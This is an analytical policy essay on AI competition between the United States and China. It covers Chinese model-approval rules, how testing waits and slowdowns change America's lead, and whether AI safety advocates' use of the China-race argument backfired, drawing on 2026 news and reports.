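Chinese developers also face rules, although people who say that rules would let China pull ahead often assume they don't. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The technical standard under which developers should screen their training data for political content also covers model outputs. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer.

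Getting approval to release an AI model in China can take a long time. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. California's SB 53 requires no approval before release, so China is stricter in that respect.

But the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer can train and study a better model while officials review the previous one. The rules probably delay Chinese releases more than Chinese research, and they don't prove that American developers could accept any rule without losing ground. Still, comparisons should treat both countries' industries as regulated. If reviews delay releases by a month in both countries, the gap between released models stays the same.

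Other Chinese policies may do more to slow progress. Wang mentions Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips, and Chinese lab heads' fear that the state could turn on them as it turned on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. Partly for these reasons, he has become less confident over the past year that China's system will win in the long run.

### A wait before release and a slower pace

A delayed release and slower research affect the lead differently, though opponents of federal testing often treat any delay as lost progress. Suppose America leads by eight months and a law makes its developers wait 90 days before every release. Models due in January, May and September would come out in April, August and December. The releases would still be four months apart, because developers would keep working on the next model during the wait. The lead in released models would drop once, from eight months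 to five, while the lead inside the labs would stay at eight.

Now suppose a different rule slows progress itself by 5 percent, perhaps because it takes up 5 percent of researchers' time. Over two years, American developers would make 22.8 months of progress instead of 24, and the lead would shrink by 1.2 months. That is less than the reduction from the 90-day wait, but it keeps growing. After five years the two rules would have reduced the lead by the same amount, and after a little more than 13 years the 5 percent slowdown would have eliminated the lead.

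| Lead in this illustration, in months | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait, released models | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90-day wait, models inside the labs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 percent slower progress, both | 8 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5 |

Which loss is worse depends on why the lead matters. Someone who measures the lead by market share would consider a delay in release a large loss, because customers can only buy what companies have released. Someone who fears that the first country to automate AI research will stay ahead would care more about the models inside the labs, which a delay in release hardly affects. The testing order that President Trump signed in June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days, so by this arithmetic it would shorten the lead in released models by at most one month.

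The example leaves out two things that would make a wait less harmful. Chinese labs that distill American models couldn't start until those models came out, so some Chinese releases would also be delayed. And the government could use the time to repair its own systems. AISI describes the lead in cyber ability as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can get open models with similar abilities.

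It also leaves out some drawbacks of waiting. A company earns nothing from a model while it waits, and learns nothing from users about the model's faults. A rule that also stopped the company from using the model internally would do more harm, because it would slow research. Lifland therefore estimates that Amodei's longer waiting period could delay the automation of white-collar work by more than the wait itself. Someone judging a testing bill by its effect on the lead should first check what developers may do with a model during the wait, then how long the wait is.

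The assumption of steady progress is also a simplification. If AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, losing a month later could matter far more than losing a month now.

### Paying for training data

Copyright law could make American developers pay for copyrighted work or lose access to it as training data, and the two would affect the lead differently. A developer might have to pay for the right to use such work each time it trained a major new model. If each payment were $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic paid to settle with authors, it would equal 2 to 6 percent of Alexander's estimate of the cost of training GPT-6. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by between three days and three weeks, far less than the chip sales he opposed would.

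Losing the data altogether would shrink the lead more than paying for it would, though no one has measured by how many months. The argument for staying ahead of China is therefore much stronger against a ban on using the data for training than against a requirement to pay for it.

### Rules that could lengthen the lead

Alexander argues that some safety rules might leave America further ahead. Measures that stop an AI from escaping a data center also help keep Chinese spies out. Location tags on chips would help enforce a future pause and make smuggling harder in the meantime. Light rules now might also prevent a disaster that would lead a panicked government to impose much harsher ones.

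The case for security is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a security rule uses up six days of an eight-month lead, and a theft would erase the whole lead. On average, the rule would preserve more of the lead than it used up if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than about 2.5 percentage points. A real theft would probably erase only part of the lead, so the rule would have to lower the chance by somewhat more. Even so, the required reduction is small for a rule that works.

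Existing rules may not work that well. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest law on AI cybersecurity, but the part he quotes only requires companies to report how they protect their weights. A company could report weak protection and still comply. Publicity may push it to do better, but a required minimum standard would be more likely to lengthen the lead. It would also cost more.

Some people who want faster AI development also support combining security with speed. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, Croucher (2026) wants the country to accelerate, but argues that speed, security and safety "become one strategy" once AI starts building AI. This is plausible for security, as Aschenbrenner had argued, but less obvious for other safety work. Spending two months studying a model's faults uses up two months of the lead, unless the study also makes the model more useful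 or prevents an accident that would have taken longer to deal with.

Safety rules might also help adoption by increasing trust, as Autumn Dorsey argued in opposing federal preemption. Wang likewise thinks the country can pull further ahead only if Americans settle their fears about AI. But nobody has shown that people in states with AI laws use AI more, and California's law is so recent that it has probably changed few people's habits.

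## Whether safety advocates' use of the argument backfired

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think their own side made a mistake by arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Their charge has four parts:

- Safety advocates made the argument more respectable, and opponents of regulation then used it against them.
- They made it look disloyal to call for slower development.
- They made people in China more hostile to American warnings about AI.
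- They gave American AI companies a reason to speed up.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for the rest.

### Who argued from competition with China, and who refused

Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner are the best-known safety advocates who made this argument. Both used "America's lead" mainly to mean the gap between the two countries' best models. Others worked less publicly. Transformer, citing a report in Wired, traces the Biden administration's chip controls to several people who had overlapped at the Georgetown think tank CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers, but the label "safety advocate" fits them less well because they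 were better known for their work on national security.

Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funded CSET and RAND, also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Other safety advocates refused to use competition with China as an argument. An open letter in 2023 asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whichever country was ahead. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Chinese commentary on the event stressed Sanders's idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear deals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race a dangerous fiction, also works on catastrophic risk, so the disagreement over the argument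 is partly between people in the same field.

The dispute goes back to at least August 2023, when a safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, to complain about its newsletter. The center had written that "China" was smuggling chips, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own chip industry, as if a single person had planned all of it. The researcher objected that smugglers, companies and the government have different aims, and warned that us-against-them language makes people think less clearly and overlook deals that would benefit both countries. A reader replied that governments matter here because Washington plainly cares whether Google or Alibaba gets more chips.

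The letter shows that someone in the movement saw the danger early, but not that the harm followed. The newsletter was also fairly mild. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the executive who had told Trump in an advertisement that America must win the AI war. That was a much closer association with people promoting a race. But the paper argued that countries might deter each other from building superintelligence, which is different from urging one of them to build it first.

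### Whether they gave the argument credibility

Technology companies used the argument before most safety advocates did. Sam Altman reportedly made his pitch to intelligence officials in 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in April 2018. A critic could count Altman as a safety advocate, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit that said it wanted to make AI safe. CSET opened in 2019. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, and Dario Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies that October, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

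Military officials didn't need safety advocates to introduce them to the argument either. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the Pentagon on AI, Transformer reports.

Safety advocates could still have made an existing argument more convincing. One way to check is to see which version their opponents used. After ChatGPT came out, the idea spread among officials in Washington that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued for versions of this idea. At the Trump White House, Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks instead made the case in terms of market share. Andreessen Horowitz's letter against SB 1047 cited a newspaper article on the narrowing gap with China, not Aschenbrenner. In 2025 nearly everyone cited DeepSeek. So the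 opponents of regulation mostly had their own version of the argument and evidence for it.

The charge that the argument backfired is more plausible for the Biden administration, because some of its senior officials took safety advocates' ideas seriously. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials came back to China. Democrats were the most likely to support safety rules, so convincing them that staying ahead of China was vital could have done more harm than convincing Republicans. But Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo, both Democrats, opposed SB 1047 mostly for other reasons.

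Safety advocates who called the lead vital could also no longer dismiss the warning that a safety rule would help China, as someone who doubts that there is a race can. Amodei, for example, has to show each time that the rule would barely reduce the lead. This was probably a small loss, because few senators would have listened to someone who told them China didn't matter.

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety advocates' use of the argument helped opponents of regulation. Researchers could count how often those opponents cite Anthropic, Aschenbrenner or RAND in their letters, testimony and lobbying papers. They could also show people the claim that a safety bill would help China, and tell half of them that AI safety researchers also consider the US lead vital. If that half turned against the bill more often, the case that the argument backfired would be much stronger. For now, the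 timing suggests that opponents would have used the argument about as effectively without safety advocates' help.

### Whether they made slowing down look disloyal

After Sanders's panel, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said Chinese propaganda was meant to convince Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

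An American politician who calls for caution alongside Chinese scientists evidently draws criticism for it. But none of these critics was a safety advocate. Schmidt and Marc Andreessen used China to argue against caution in 2023, before Aschenbrenner or Amodei wrote the essays that people now blame.

Amodei's position further supports the charge. In September 2026 he wrote that America's lead limits how long its developers can slow down. By that reasoning, anyone who wants a longer slowdown without a deal with China is asking America to fall behind. So Lifland, who thinks safety may require many years of slower development, has to argue against Amodei, a prominent safety advocate, as well as Sacks.

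Amodei's defenders could answer that people find a slowdown easier to accept if the person proposing it also promises to stay ahead of China. Musk and Altman both endorsed his essay within hours. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay the same day. Mok also points out that all three men had competitive, financial and political interests to consider, so it is hard to know how much the passages on China influenced them.

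Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew wide attention without mentioning China. It accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and had 172 million views when Mok wrote. Its reach casts doubt on the idea that safety advocates have to sound tough on China before anyone will listen, though views don't show agreement.

Amodei's long record of wanting to restrain China also didn't protect him from President Trump's scorn. When Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent. This is strong evidence that the argument can hinder safety measures, but weak evidence that safety advocates' use of it backfired, because Trump didn't need them to tell him to beat China.

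Pollsters could test this part of the charge by mentioning America's lead to only half of their respondents, then asking all of them whether people who want a pause are putting the country at risk. Existing polls find that most Americans want AI companies to face more rules or tests, so the public doesn't seem to find caution disloyal in general. Officials and members of Congress may be more sensitive to the accusation, and interviews with their staff would test that better than a public poll.

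### Whether they hardened attitudes in China

Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in one of the discussions brought up that line and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

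This is firsthand evidence that American talk of a race can hurt safety advocates in China, but it doesn't show that American safety advocates caused the harm. The participant complained about a plan by Trump officials, who would have written about winning whether or not Aschenbrenner had published anything.

The best evidence on safety writing itself suggests the opposite, at least up to the spring of 2026. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, analyzed 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western works for the study in AI Frontiers. The works were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which America and China race to superintelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology* and *AI 2027* probably each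 reached more than a million Chinese readers.

About 85 percent of the Chinese articles and posts took no position on the work they described, and most treated it seriously. AI Era, an influential account on the messaging app WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant" shortly after he published an essay describing the Chinese Communist Party as a threat that could lead to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

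Many Chinese readers never saw that part. Only 43 percent of the articles and posts mentioned competition between the two countries, and only 18 percent of those about Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". The fellow thinks editors and contributors probably made these changes without orders from the state.

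The study therefore shows that Chinese media were willing to discuss AI's dangers fairly neutrally, even when the warnings came from Americans who wanted to contain China. But it can't show how readers would have reacted to the full text. Officials and researchers who read English could see all of it, and they matter more for any agreement.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay was much harsher. Asked about it on September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

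A longer Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, gave a commercial explanation, saying that once people believe AI will decide national security, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" and value it more highly.

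Some of the anger came before Amodei's essay. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry used similar words, but on September 9, three days before Amodei published the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American accusations of distillation. Anthropic shares some of the blame because it had made the same accusations, but three US security agencies had just endorsed them.

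The most worrying evidence concerns Chinese engineers. On September 13 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) found that comments on the sites where Chinese technologists gather were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks it reflects a wider change among Chinese technologists, who used to believe that they and their American counterparts wanted similar things. Many now think the Americans are simply anti-Chinese.

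Zhang also explains why political analysts in Beijing react so badly to Amodei's essays. They look for financial motives and a coordinated plot against China, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. If Amodei warns about AI and demands chip controls in the same essay, they can easily treat the warning as a cover for the controls. He might have avoided some of this by publishing the two separately, though the analysts would presumably have connected them anyway.

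This part of the charge has the best evidence of the four, but the evidence is still mostly correlational. The DeepSeek post came a day after Amodei's essay, but it also followed the distillation advisory and the release of a new DeepSeek model. People who comment on viral posts also aren't a representative sample of Chinese engineers. Chip controls probably did more than any essay to turn Chinese labs against America. Safety advocates share some of the responsibility because they helped win those controls, but many people with no interest in AI safety wanted the controls too.

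Someone could repeat the 61-source study using Chinese coverage of the September essay. If far less than 85 percent of that coverage were neutral, while coverage of Western safety writing that didn't criticize China stayed neutral, Amodei's wording would be the most likely cause. A regular survey of Chinese AI researchers would be even better, because it would also include people who don't post.

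### The talks between Washington and Beijing

If hostility to American safety writing had done serious damage, Beijing should have become less willing to discuss AI safety. In a September 9 statement, the commerce ministry accused America of seeking hegemony, but it also said that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI and that China was willing to take part. The presidents had reached that agreement before Amodei's September essay.

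Beijing did not withdraw after the essay. On September 16, two days after the foreign ministry's rebuke, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the American side was willing to discuss dangers the two countries share. By September 21 the two sides had met. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, part of wider trade talks, as candid and constructive.

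Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentences in which they announced this, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

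On November 10 Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The next meeting was a harder test, because three days before it the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented American chips. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, about nuclear weapons.

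China has kept talking despite chip controls and American essays. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Xi has reasons besides safety to ask, since global rules could slow the country that is ahead. But Beijing's anger at Amodei doesn't look like the main obstacle to an agreement.

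However, the agreements so far require little of either country, and none of them limits how fast anyone develops AI. A deal to limit the pace would require much more trust, because each side would have to let the other check what its labs were doing. Hostile attitudes would therefore matter more in negotiating one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in September what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while America restricts China's access to computing power, ABC News reported.

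American opinion could be a problem too. In a 2026 reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. The adviser admits that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would make a deal. Still, Amodei wants Americans to fear China enough to keep the chip controls and trust it enough to sign an agreement, and the study suggests that these aims conflict.

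Defenders of the safety advocates draw a more favorable conclusion from the talks. Bessent credited America's lead with making a safety protocol possible, as Anthropic would have predicted, but he had an obvious reason to say so. Both governments had a new reason to worry after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has since called for faster work on managing AI's risks. China may have agreed to talk because of America's lead or because it feared the technology, and only the governments' records could show which mattered more.

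Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Analysts told CNA that the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal would test how long the better relations last (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

### Whether they gave AI companies a reason to speed up

Aschenbrenner called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants to beat China. American companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. His essays may have encouraged some investors, but competition with each other gave the companies enough reason to build. The researcher who complained to the Center for AI Safety in 2023 similarly argued that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's chip supply than about Alibaba's, because they compete for the same customers.

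Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That is good evidence that they were racing, but it doesn't show what part China played. Liu Shengyu gave a similar account from inside DeepSeek. Liu was worried about losing a career, not about which country would win, and expected AI to match Liu's own coding ability within about a year. Liu still saw no point in slacking off, because other companies' models would improve anyway.

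Chinese competition has sometimes made American companies move faster. After DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward. But he was reacting to a rival product, and would have had the same reason to do so even if no safety advocate had written about China.

Safety advocates may have sped up AI more by starting a company than by using the argument about China. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. This competition would have put pressure on OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

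The argument probably works better as an excuse for executives who already want to go fast. They can tell employees and regulators that stopping would only help China, and this claim is more convincing if people known for worrying about safety agree. In 2026, though, Amodei used the lead over China as a reason to slow down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training.

The companies' internal messages would show how often executives mentioned China when they approved a training run or moved up a release, and whether they had safety writers in mind. Until someone sees them, rivalry among American companies is enough to explain most of the companies' speed.

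### What safety advocates got in return

The chip controls were the biggest policy that safety advocates helped to win, and they could have added far more time to the lead over China than all the safety laws so far have used up. A longer lead makes AI safer only if developers use some of the extra time for safety work, and they showed little sign of doing so before 2026.

Safety advocates also kept Washington interested in testing and security when the word "safety" had become unpopular there. The Trump administration kept CAISI as a testing body, much as Anthropic had asked, though OpenAI had also proposed a role for it.

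Anthropic still supported ordinary safety laws while using the China argument. In May 2026, the same week that Anthropic called for stricter export controls, it and OpenAI both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI labs, Axios reported. That week Christopher Lehane, who had listed China's advantages for the White House a year earlier, proposed a global system for governing AI that China might join.

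Opponents of regulation have also often lost despite citing China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. These results limit how much harm safety advocates can have done by strengthening the argument. They don't rule out some harm, because many senators had other reasons for their votes, and stronger bills might have come sooner if fewer people had worried about China. Mythos may well have done more to build support for federal safety bills than anyone's argument did.

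Defenders of the safety advocates say that opponents of regulation would have cited China anyway, because so many people in Washington already wanted to beat it. If so, Washington might also have restricted chip sales without the advocates' help. The first Trump administration had already limited what American companies could sell to Huawei. The defenders can reasonably reply that a few well-placed officials can decide how a rule is written, even if they can't change how everyone in Washington argues. The memos and drafts behind the October 2022 controls would show how much those officials' fears about advanced AI influenced the rule.
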